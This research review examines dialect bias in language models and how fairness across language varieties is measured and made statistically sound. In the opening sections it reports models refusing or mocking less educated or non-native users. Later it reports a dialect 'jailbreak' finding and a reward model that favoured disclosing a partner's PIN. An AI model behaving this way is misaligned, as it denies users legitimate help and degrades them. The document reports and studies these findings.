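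Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% in the control. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of these users' questions and Llama 3 refused 1.8%, both slightly less than in their controls. Claude answered questions about subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and drugs for some users but refused to answer the same questions for others.

The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. In one refusal, Claude told a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". These percentages are shares of refusals, so most users would not have met such language. If the 43.7% rate also held for less educated non-native speakers, about one in 20 of their questions would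 have received a condescending refusal.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and models may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also relies on biographies that few people would type before a question, and the researchers regard some of them as caricatures. But an assistant that remembers past conversations might have similar information about a user.

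In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions, the user stated in standard English that he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white.

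Of the 1,743 responses that the researchers flagged, 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, and hardly any were refusals on safety grounds. Stating that the user was Black produced 630 evasions, compared with 116 for the AAE instruction, 95 for the plain SAE instruction and 16 for the Singaporean one.

Haq and Saldías call the effect of dialect a "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards, because refusals were far less common than in the conditions with stated identities. The name is misleading for AAE. The plain SAE instruction led to slightly fewer evasions than the AAE one, so the improvement came from leaving out the biography. The researchers also used only one instruction per variety, drafted with a language model's help. The AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and a more natural sentence might have had a different effect.

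The quality of the completions, measured by their similarity to the original Wikipedia text, followed the same pattern, but the differences were tiny. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a stated Black identity lowered the score by 0.008 compared with a stated white identity, and AAE lowered it by 0.003 compared with SAE.

In the system by Klisura and colleagues, a label such as "African American English" in the dialect descriptions also gives the model information about the user's likely race. Designers who use such labels should check whether the labels increase refusals or change the tone of the answers.

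### Tests on models from 2026

Few of these results come from recent models. The main exception is Yang's study from August 2026, which includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a corrected version of ReDial with 1,200 problems. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE, so its error rate was about a third higher in AAE (12.0%) than in SAE (8.9%). Without step-by-step reasoning, it solved 63.3% in SAE and 59.6% in AAE.

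All eight models in this test did worse in AAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points with reasoning. But the worst failure of 2024 has largely disappeared. GPT-4o's success rate on ReDial's planning problems had fallen by 47 points in AAE, whereas GPT-5.5's fell from 96.4% to 92.9%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Yang removed duplicates, changed some instructions and required answers in seconds.

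GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, and long reasoning problems are a poor guide to short questions about a privacy policy. Research also tends to lag behind releases. The study by De Timmerman and colleagues appeared in November 2026 but tested models from April 2025. Yang measured accuracy but not refusals or tone, so the 11% refusal rate from 2024 describes Claude 3 Opus and is not an estimate for any current model.

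## Formulas for fairness across groups

A test of a privacy assistant on six varieties of English produces six scores. To compare two assistants, designers often reduce each set of scores to one number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists six formulas for this. Such formulas can rank the same two assistants in opposite orders because each suits a different view of what makes a distribution of scores fair. In the formulas below, K is the number of varieties, yₖ is the score for variety k, and ȳ is the average of the K scores.

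### Differences between varieties

Klisura and colleagues define disparity as the largest difference between any two varieties:

Δ = max yₖ − min yₖ

A designer improves Δ by bringing the scores of the best-served and worst-served varieties closer together. The scores of the varieties in between don't affect it. A system that scores 0.60 on five varieties and 0.50 on one has the same Δ as a system that scores 0.60 on one and 0.50 on five. Adding a variety to the test can widen Δ but never narrow it, so a Δ from six varieties isn't comparable with a Δ from 50.

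The average difference from SAE compares the standard variety with all the others:

D = y(SAE) − average score of the other varieties

D falls when any other variety improves, but it also falls when SAE gets worse. It is negative if the other varieties score higher on average, and a variety scoring above SAE can cancel out one scoring below it. Averaging the absolute differences prevents this.

Klisura and colleagues write that they report this average difference, but the figures in their "AVG Diff" column match another formula, the mean absolute deviation:

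MAD = (1/K) Σ |yₖ − ȳ|

One measure of fairness is the average distance of each variety's score from the mean across all varieties, including Standard American English (SAE). For GPT-4o-mini on PrivacyQA without worked examples, the reported value is 0.022, while the average difference from SAE is 0.070. A reader who confused the two measures would think the gap from SAE was less than a third of its actual size.

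### Minimum scores

The worst-group score is min yₖ. It rises only when the worst-served variety improves, so raising the other five leaves it unchanged, even if that widens the gap.

The share of groups above a minimum depends on a floor, t:

S(t) = (number of varieties with yₖ ≥ t) / K

This measure improves when a variety rises above the floor, but it doesn't reflect how far below the floor a variety lies. The easiest way to improve it is therefore to work on the varieties just under the floor and neglect the worst ones. The result also depends heavily on t, and a company that sets t after seeing its scores can make almost any system pass.

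### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies it to differences between languages. One way to write it is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2K²ȳ)

The sums run over every pair of varieties, so every score affects G, not just the highest and lowest. *GlobalBench* (2023), a project that tracks language technology across the world's languages, uses G to measure equity. G is 0 when every language has the same score and approaches 1 when a system serves only one of many languages.

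A lower G counts as fairer. G falls when a high-scoring variety loses points and a low-scoring one gains them, and also when every variety gains the same number of points, which leaves Δ unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change G. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a G of 0.071, and so do scores of 0.40 and 0.30, though most people would much rather use the first system in either variety.

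Relative measures also depend on whether one counts right or wrong answers. In Yang's test of GPT-5.5, accuracy was 1.04 times as high in SAE as in AAE, while the error rate was 1.35 times as high in AAE as in SAE. The absolute difference is 3.1 percentage points either way.

### The generalised entropy index

Faisal and colleagues, who tested spoken questions in 24 dialects, used an index that starts from individual questions instead of group averages. They assumed that a user's benefit from an answer, b, is directly proportional to its F1 score. For n questions with an average benefit of μ, the index is:

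E = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

They set α to 2, which makes E half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The index then splits exactly into two parts. In these formulas, group g has n_g questions, an average benefit of μ_g and an index of its own, E_g:

Within groups = Σ (n_g/n) (μ_g/μ)² E_g

Between groups = ½ Σ (n_g/n) [(μ_g/μ)² − 1]

Suppose a system answers the same 100 questions in SAE and AAE, and gets 80 right in SAE and 60 in AAE. A right answer has a benefit of 1 and a wrong one 0. The within-group part is 0.204 and the between-group part is 0.010, for a total of 0.214. If the system instead gets 70 right in each variety, the between-group part drops to zero, but the within-group part rises to 0.214, so the total is the same. When answers are simply right or wrong, the total depends only on overall accuracy, p, and equals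 (1 − p)/2p. It doesn't show whether one group receives most of the wrong answers, so a designer worried about language groups needs the between-group part.

On the task of finding a short answer, Faisal and colleagues report an unfairness score of 0.090 for Kiswahili and 0.078 for English. They attribute the Kiswahili score to a wide discrepancy between Kenyan and Tanzanian speakers, but those two groups differed by only 1.8 F1 points, compared with 4.8 points across the English varieties. A gap of 1.8 points around an average of 43.2 contributes about 0.0002 to the score, so nearly all of the 0.090 presumably comes from differences between individual questions.

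The within-group part still has some value. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that theories of distributive justice are typically concerned with individuals. An AAE speaker who gets a wrong answer doesn't benefit from other AAE speakers getting right ones.

### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Philosophers disagree about what makes one distribution better than another, and three of their answers correspond roughly to the formulas above. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguished two of these answers that people often confuse.

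*Equality.* The kind of egalitarianism that concerns Parfit most holds that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Δ, the average difference from SAE, the mean absolute deviation, the Gini coefficient and the between-group part of the entropy index all fit this view, because each reaches its best value when every variety has the same score.

On what Parfit calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. Similarly, a person's claim to help depends on how well off she is, not on how far she is below someone else.

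*Sufficiency.* On this view, everyone should reach a certain minimum, and inequality above the minimum is acceptable. The share of groups above a floor measures progress towards that goal, which a system reaches only when the share is 100%. (The literature on fair machine learning also uses "sufficiency" for an unrelated statistical criterion.)

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) turns these views into criteria for comparing systems. For two groups, its version of priority maximises this sum:

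k × (score of the worse-off group) + (score of the better-off group), with k greater than 1

A larger k gives more weight to the worse-off group. As k grows without limit, only the worst-off group matters, and priority becomes maximin, the rule of choosing the system with the highest worst-group score.

The three views can conflict. Suppose one assistant scores 0.70 in SAE and 0.66 in AAE, and another scores 0.95 and 0.65. Equality favours the first, whose gap is 0.04 rather than 0.30. Maximin also favours the first, by 0.01. Priority with k = 2 favours the second, by 2.25 to 2.02, as does any k below 25. With a floor of 0.65, sufficiency gives no reason to prefer either. Many AAE speakers would probably choose the second assistant if it had any other advantage, since they would lose only one correct answer in a hundred. Others might resent using a product that worked much better for SAE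 speakers.

Researchers don't always use the formula that fits the view they cite. Faisal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls to support narrowing the gap between unequal accuracies. But the principle Rawls is known for in this debate, the difference principle, is a form of maximin. It permits any gap that benefits the worst-off group, so it supports the worst-group score much better than it supports Δ.

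### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Parfit asks us to imagine blinding everyone who can see, without giving their eyes to the blind. The result would be more equal, but no one would be better off. His Levelling Down Objection is that nothing about this result would be good. This is a stronger claim than that blinding people is wrong, which egalitarians can accept because they also value people's welfare.

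The gap between language varieties can shrink while scores fall for all of them, as in the results Klisura and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini on PolicyQA. With worked examples in its prompt, the model scored between 0.423 and 0.478 on the six varieties. Without them, it scored between 0.323 and 0.352. Removing the examples narrows Δ from 0.055 to 0.029 and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.021 to 0.015, so the prompt without examples counts as fairer by both measures, even though every variety scores at least 0.080 lower.

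Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field routinely closes gaps between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can first have it flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to continue, and a gap remains. The designers can still close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk, which helps no one and leaves some cancers undetected.

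Many fairness methods narrow the gap between groups by lowering performance, even though no one chose that approach. A program that must equalise two groups while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible will change its decisions on the cases it is least sure about, because those changes reduce accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default". They cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap by lowering performance for every group. Such losses are hard to notice when researchers publish only the gap.

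Their alternative, which they call a minimum rate constraint, sets a floor for every group. They tested it on Adult, a common dataset of people's incomes. When they required men and women to receive positive decisions at equal rates, the rate for the better-off group fell. When they instead required a minimum rate for each group, the rate for the worse-off group rose until it matched the other, and then both rose together. Overall accuracy still fell, because more than three quarters of the people in the data should have received a negative decision.

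In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that the levelling down objection to equality gets its force from a false assumption, that a situation can't be worse in any respect if it is worse for no one. Suppose mass murderers end up with better lives than saints, and this makes nobody's life worse than it would otherwise have been. Temkin holds that the outcome is still worse in one respect, because it is unjust. If injustice can be bad without being bad for anyone, so can inequality. Temkin writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some are, but he wouldn't blind anyone.

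Temkin adds that people who favour priority also judge outcomes by something besides the size of the benefits to people. They think the world improves more when a benefit goes to a badly off person than when an equal benefit goes to a well-off one.

Parfit (2012) replies in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection doesn't need Temkin's general assumption. A person can believe that undeserved rewards are bad even when they hurt nobody, and still see nothing good in everyone becoming equally badly off. Parfit concedes that the objection isn't decisive, though he thinks it has considerable force.

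The dispute makes little difference to the PolicyQA case, because neither Temkin nor Parfit would delete the worked examples. Temkin could say that deleting them would make the assistant fairer in one respect but worse overall, and Parfit could say that it would simply make the assistant worse. Both positions are reasons not to use a gap as the only target.

Levelling down can sometimes serve another goal. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. A developer could likewise withhold an assistant that works well only in SAE, to give itself a commercial reason to improve it. Taking away an advantage can also be fair when people compete for something scarce, such as university places. But one person's correct answer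 about a privacy policy doesn't use up anyone else's, so scarcity is rarely a reason to make an assistant less accurate in SAE.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-R1 on PrivacyQA

Klisura and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, with worked examples in its prompt. They compared the model alone (the baseline) with their two-agent system, in which one prompt translates and checks while another answers. These are the F1 scores:

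| Variety | Baseline | Two-agent system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.581 | 0.533 | −0.048 |
| Rural AAE | 0.549 | 0.606 | +0.057 |
| Jamaican | 0.547 | 0.585 | +0.038 |
| Aboriginal | 0.517 | 0.581 | +0.064 |
| Welsh | 0.556 | 0.557 | +0.001 |
| Southwest England | 0.541 | 0.569 | +0.028 |

Five varieties improve, and SAE falls from first place to last. Some of these changes may be noise, but taken at face value they divide the measures neatly:

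| Measure | Baseline | Two-agent system | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference, Δ | 0.064 | 0.073 | Baseline |
| Average difference from SAE, D | 0.039 | −0.047 | Baseline (by size) |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.014 | 0.019 | Baseline |
| Gini coefficient | 0.0186 | 0.0224 | Baseline |
| Between-group entropy (α = 2) | 0.00060 | 0.00081 | Baseline |
| Worst-group score | 0.517 | 0.533 | Two-agent |
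| Share of varieties at 0.55 or above | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Two-agent |

The average score, which isn't a measure of fairness, also rises, from 0.549 to 0.572.

The baseline is fairer by every measure of equality because its scores are closer together. A decrease in the average difference from SAE is not always progress. Here it fell from 0.039 to −0.047, which means the gap reversed and grew.

The two-agent system is fairer by the measures of priority and sufficiency. Ranked from lowest to highest, its scores are higher than the baseline's at every rank, so any priority formula that treats the varieties alike will favour it, whatever the weight. No floor favours the baseline, though some produce a tie. With a floor of 0.54, for example, each system has five varieties above the floor and one below it, which is Aboriginal English for the baseline and SAE for the two-agent system.

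Klisura and colleagues count this result as a success, even though Δ, their measure of disparity, went up. They describe the loss in SAE as slight and say the system can "reallocate capacity toward fairness". Their conclusion makes sense only if fairness means helping the varieties that did badly before, which is closer to giving priority to the worse-off than to the equality in their formula.

For access to privacy information, priority seems the better standard. Whether a speaker of Aboriginal English switches off location tracking depends on the answer she gets, not on how accurate the answers are for someone else. By that standard the two-agent system is an improvement, but SAE speakers can fairly complain that their loss was avoidable. The same system without worked examples scored between 0.566 and 0.583, higher than the baseline in all six varieties. Its Δ was 0.017 and its average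 0.577, so it beats both of the other systems on every measure in the table. Switching to it from the two-agent system with examples would lower the score much only for rural AAE, from 0.606 to 0.579.

### What to decide before choosing a formula

A designer must decide how much weight to give each group. The averages above weight each variety equally, although far more people may write in some than in others. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) considers weighting each language by its number of speakers. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users write in SAE and the rest are divided equally among the other five varieties. The two-agent system with worked examples, which raises the equally weighted average, would then lower the average score from 0.573 to 0.542. The user-weighted average rises only if SAE users make up less than about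 44% of the total. Weighting by users reflects the typical user's experience, but a small group's score can then fall with little effect on the average.

All these formulas treat a higher F1 as a greater benefit, and Faisal and colleagues assume that benefit is directly proportional to F1. *Systematic Inequalities* warns that the relation between measured performance and usefulness may be complex. A wrong answer can still score highly on PolicyQA, so language groups with equal F1 scores could still receive unequal numbers of dangerous mistakes. If a system often declines questions that the policy does answer, including unanswerable questions in the comparison may also hide the problem.

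If the measure has a floor, it should be based on something outside the test, such as the accuracy below which people would be safer without the assistant. A designer who prefers priority has to choose k, and one who values both equality and accuracy has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Parfit admits that neither view supplies these weights and that we have to use our judgement. It is better to make that judgement before the scores show which system it will favour.

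Mittelstadt and colleagues think gaps are useful as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, and object mainly to using them to choose which system to release. A company could follow that advice by monitoring Δ, choosing between systems on their worst-group and average scores, and publishing the score for every variety. It would still need a rule for cases like the loss in SAE. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose accepting a loss for one group only if another group's improvement depends on it.

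## Errors in measured gaps

A formula for fairness treats each variety's score as exact, but the score depends partly on which questions are in the test and on randomness in the model's answers. Two varieties that a system serves equally well will therefore rarely get identical scores. Chance is as likely to make a single score too low as too high, but it makes the gap between scores look wider on average than it is, because a gap can't fall below zero.

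For example, if someone flips two fair coins 100 times each, the expected number of heads is 50 for both, but the two totals will differ by 5.6 on average.

### The correction for chance

Lum and colleagues found this upward bias in all six of the disparity measures they examined. In one simulation they divided 5,000 people evenly among anywhere from five to 150 groups, and every measure exaggerated the true differences more as the groups became more numerous and smaller. The variance is the easiest measure to correct, because its bias has an exact formula. If V is the variance of the K observed scores, T is the variance of the true scores and σₖ is the standard error of group k's score, then on average:

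V = T + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

The correction is to estimate the standard errors and subtract the average of their squares:

estimated T = V − (1/K) Σ σₖ²

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and the test includes 50 people from each. The true variance between groups is zero, but the observed variance will average 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points.

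Researchers often estimate a result's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from their own data. This adds a second round of chance variation. To correct for both rounds, Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap sample. In 1,000 simulations with truly equal groups, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero without the second correction, but did at least 99% of the time with it.

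The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a program to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared how often it recognised the high earners in different racial and age groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences by race and by age, but the corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.

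With very small groups, even the direction of a gap is unreliable. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) examined a program that predicted occupations. In most small samples, the program recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, but in some the gap reversed. The smallest test sets contained 41 predicted surgeons.

### How wide a gap chance can produce on PrivacyQA

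Klisura and colleagues don't state how many pairs of questions and policy sentences they scored. The poster by Bernaga and colleagues, which describes an earlier version of the system built on GPT-3.5-turbo, gives a total of 10,922 examples, but its counts of 5,549 relevant and 5,474 irrelevant examples add up to 11,023. This discrepancy hardly affects the calculation below, but the calculation does depend on the assumption that the 2025 tests were about the same size.

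If a system labels a proportion p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is:

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an accuracy of 0.60 and 11,000 items, the standard error (σ) is 0.0047. This is only approximate for the published F1 scores, because F1 isn't a simple proportion. If six varieties had the same true accuracy, their highest and lowest scores would differ by an average of 2.53 standard errors, or 0.012. With 50 varieties, the average difference would be 4.50 standard errors, or 0.021.

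The smallest gap across six varieties that Klisura and colleagues report on PrivacyQA is 0.017, for DeepSeek-R1 in the two-agent system without worked examples. GPT-4o-mini's smallest is 0.019. Under the same assumptions, if a system performed equally well on all six varieties, chance would still produce a gap of at least 0.017 about one time in ten, and of at least 0.019 about one time in twenty. The 0.017 is the smallest of six results for the two-agent system, so it may be low partly by chance.

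GPT-4o-mini's original gap of 0.093 is about eight times what chance would produce, and there is little doubt that the system narrowed it. It is unclear whether the remaining gap is real, or whether a system with a gap of 0.017 is any fairer than one with a gap of 0.025.

Two features of the test complicate the calculation, in opposite directions. First, every variety has the same questions, and a question that is hard in one is usually hard in the others. An unlucky choice of questions therefore lowers all the scores and mostly doesn't change the gap. If r is the correlation between a model's results on the same items in two varieties, the expected range is multiplied by √(1 − r). For GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ in SAE and AAE, Pan and colleagues' published figures imply an r of about 0.7.

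Second, each question comes with many items. Ravichander and colleagues set aside 400 questions about eight policies for testing. If the 11,000 items came from these questions, each question supplied about 27 items. A model that misreads a question may mislabel many of its items, so 27 items from one question provide less information than 27 items from different questions. The usual adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)c), where m is the number of items per question and c is the correlation between results for items from the same question. With 27 items per question, even a c of 0.05 makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large.

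The table shows the expected range among equal varieties under each assumption. The value of c is only an illustration.

| Assumption | 6 varieties | 50 varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Same questions in every variety (r = 0.7) | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| About 27 items per question (c = 0.05) | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| Both | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The gap of 0.017 is nearly three times the expected range in the second row but slightly less than the range in the third row. Researchers would need the results for individual questions to settle the matter.

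The variance correction gives a similar result. The appendix to Klisura and colleagues' paper lists GPT-4o-mini's PrivacyQA scores for 47 varieties, using the two-agent system with worked examples. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.0057. If the items were independent, removing the chance variation would reduce the estimate to 0.003. Allowing for the shared questions as well raises it to 0.005, because less of the observed variation is then due to chance. Allowing only for the many items per question lowers it to zero.

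### Choosing the varieties with the lowest scores

Klisura and colleagues chose the five nonstandard varieties in their main results because these had low baseline scores. Those scores may be partly due to bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so the lowest scorers usually improve in a second test even if nobody changes the system. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a system performs equally well on 50 language varieties, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.0047. The five lowest scores would be about 0.008 below their true level on average. In a new test with independent errors, those five varieties would appear to gain about 0.008 on average, and a researcher who had changed the system between tests might wrongly attribute the gain to that change.

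Choosing the lowest-scoring varieties probably had only a modest effect on the published results. Without worked examples, the two-agent system raised GPT-4o-mini's PrivacyQA scores by an average of 0.26 for the five chosen varieties, compared with 0.22 for the other nonstandard varieties whose scores the appendix gives both before and after. Luck of the size just calculated would explain only about a fifth of that difference. Klisura and colleagues also chose the five by their averages over several models, which reduces the role of luck, and used the same rewritten questions before and after. The choice can't explain the gain of 0.22, because that gain occurred in varieties they didn't choose.

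Reporting only a few varieties can also make the remaining gap look smaller. For GPT-4o-mini with worked examples, the gap after the repair is 0.019 across the six varieties in the main results but 0.026 across the 47 in the appendix. Part of the increase comes from comparing more groups, which usually widens the gap.

Some scores also differ between the main results and the appendix. For GPT-4o-mini with worked examples but without the two-agent system, rural AAE scores 0.573 on PrivacyQA in the main results and 0.550 in the appendix. Scores for the other four chosen varieties differ by 0.010 to 0.017, while the SAE score is the same in both. The baseline gap is therefore either 0.058 or 0.070. That 0.012 difference is more than half of the 0.019 gap that remains after the repair.

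### Tests that allow for chance

When a model answers the same questions in two varieties, McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the results differ. If the model gets b questions right only in SAE and c questions right only in AAE, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o-mini answered 398 BoolQ questions correctly only in SAE and 224 only in AAE, which gives a statistic of 48.7. Pairing the questions also reduces the standard error of the 1.9-point gap to 0.27 points, compared with 0.50 if the two sets of answers had come from unrelated questions.

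Comparing 50 varieties with SAE at the 5% level should produce two or three false alarms even if there are no real differences. Lin and colleagues used the Holm correction to guard against this in their tests of 13 models. With 50 comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the sentences in PrivacyQA are not. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled once he accounted for dependence between questions that shared a passage. On another reading test it grew by only 10%.

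A simple remedy is to bootstrap whole questions, keeping each question's items and dialect versions together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of a question, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers the same method along with the Holm correction. The method also suits F1 on PrivacyQA, which isn't an average of item scores. But the test set has only eight policies, so the results would still provide little evidence of how a system performs on other policies.

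Some of the noise comes from the model, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that this noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Researchers can reduce it by averaging several answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question reduce the variance of a score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Researchers could also run the same SAE questions twice and compare the runs as if they were different varieties, since any gap between them would be due to chance.

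To avoid the selection problem, researchers can choose the varieties on one half of the questions and measure the gains on the other half. They can also report every variety but pull each score towards the average, in proportion to how much of the spread is due to chance:

pooled score = average + [T / (T + σ²)] × (observed score − average)

GPT-4o-mini's average score across 47 varieties is 0.597, and its lowest is 0.585, for Cameroonian English. If the items are independent, about a third of the variance in scores comes from real differences between varieties (T) and the rest from sampling error (σ²). The pooled score for Cameroonian English therefore keeps only T / (T + σ²), or about a third, of its gap from the average, which gives 0.593. This is a better estimate than 0.585 of what a new test would show, although pooling gives too high a score for a variety that the model really handles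 unusually badly.

### Errors in marking

A measured gap can also be wrong because of one-sided counting, unrealistic test questions or errors in marking the answers. Marking errors can widen or narrow a gap. If a fraction e of the "correct" and "incorrect" labels in a test set are wrong at random, every accuracy gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.08.

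Token F1, the measure used for PolicyQA, penalises long answers. Klisura and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a policy mentions children, where the reference answer is the single word "Children's". A correct eight-word sentence containing that word would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/8, for an F1 of 0.22. If a model tends to write longer answers to questions in one variety, its scores for that variety will be lower even when the answers are equally accurate. A prompt change that shortens answers can raise scores, so the two-agent system's instruction to answer concisely could improve token F1 even if the system understood the question no better.

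The reference answers in PolicyQA come from policies written in standard English, so token F1 also penalises answers in dialect. Against the reference answer "we do not give that business your name and address", the AAE sentence "we don't never give that business your name and address" scores 0.80. An answer that leaves out "we do not" scores slightly more, at 0.82. The problem is small while systems reply in standard English, but it would grow if designers let users choose answers in AAE. It doesn't affect the PrivacyQA test, where the system only labels sentences.

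### Bias in model judges and reward models

Researchers can instead have a language model judge the answers, which allows for differences in wording. But *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes how these judges tend to prefer longer answers, while token F1 favors shorter ones. The choice of measure could therefore decide which language variety appears to get better answers.

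Judges may also favour an answer because of its language, and which languages they favour depends on whether they compare answers or rate them one at a time. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most models preferred English when comparing an English answer with one in another language, regardless of which answer was correct. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges rated one answer at a time and gave identical content higher marks in Hindi and Hebrew than in French, Italian or Spanish. Both studies compared languages, so they don't show how a judge would treat AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides more direct evidence. All six of its open-weight models favoured SAE over AAE even when the user wrote in AAE, which suggests that they might also favour SAE as judges.

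Reward models, like judges, score answers. Developers train them to predict which answers people prefer, then use their scores to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Two rule-based programs rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE), changing the grammar and then the spelling. All 17 models identified the preferred answer less often in AAE, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, the reward model chose a refusal, but it chose an answer that disclosed a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

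When Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the answers themselves, all 17 models rated the standard English version higher than the AAE version generated by rules. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models rated standard English higher, nine rated AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the lower ratings for the rule-generated text may partly reflect its unnatural wording.

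Yang tested ten reward models on the ReDial problems, which AAE speakers rewrote, and also found no consistent penalty. On average the models favoured SAE in programming problems and AAE in logic and planning problems, though all of these effects were small, at no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. A researcher therefore can't correct for a reward model's bias by adding a fixed number of points to every AAE answer.

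Reward models were more consistent in scoring replies. When the prompt was in AAE produced by rules, all 17 models in the study by Mire and colleagues scored a standard English answer above an AAE one. If a researcher used one of these models to compare two privacy assistants, the assistant that answered in AAE would probably score lower for doing so, even if its users had asked for AAE.

Judges also add uncertainty that ordinary standard errors omit, because another judge or differently worded instructions might lead to different marks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large. Adding more questions doesn't remove this error, so researchers should also vary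 the judge and the instructions. They could check for dialect bias by having AAE speakers rewrite a sample of answers and seeing whether the judge gives both versions the same marks.

### Guessed group labels

Klisura and colleagues know the language variety of each question in their tests because a program produced the questions. A company measuring the gap among its real users usually has to guess which variety each person speaks, and wrong guesses distort the result.

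Random errors in dialect labels make the gap look smaller. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly in Standard American English (SAE) and 70% in African American English (AAE), the two groups are the same size, and a dialect detector mislabels a fifth of the questions in each. The measured accuracies will be 78% and 72%, so the measured gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six.

Dialect detection errors that are related to the system's performance can widen the measured gap instead. Suppose the system correctly answers 80% of 1,000 questions from SAE speakers. Another 1,000 questions come from AAE speakers, and the system correctly answers 60% of the 300 that contain many dialect features and 78% of the 700 that contain few. The true accuracy for AAE speakers is 72.6%, a gap of 7.4 points. But if the detector labels only the 300 questions with many features as AAE and counts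 the other 700 as SAE, the measured accuracy is 60% for AAE and 79.2% for SAE, a gap of 19.2 points.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a general formula for this kind of error. They studied medical software, where researchers often estimate a patient's race from surname and neighbourhood. Applied to a group's error rate, their formula for large samples is:

bias = [(1 − w)uε − w(1 − u)ε′] / s

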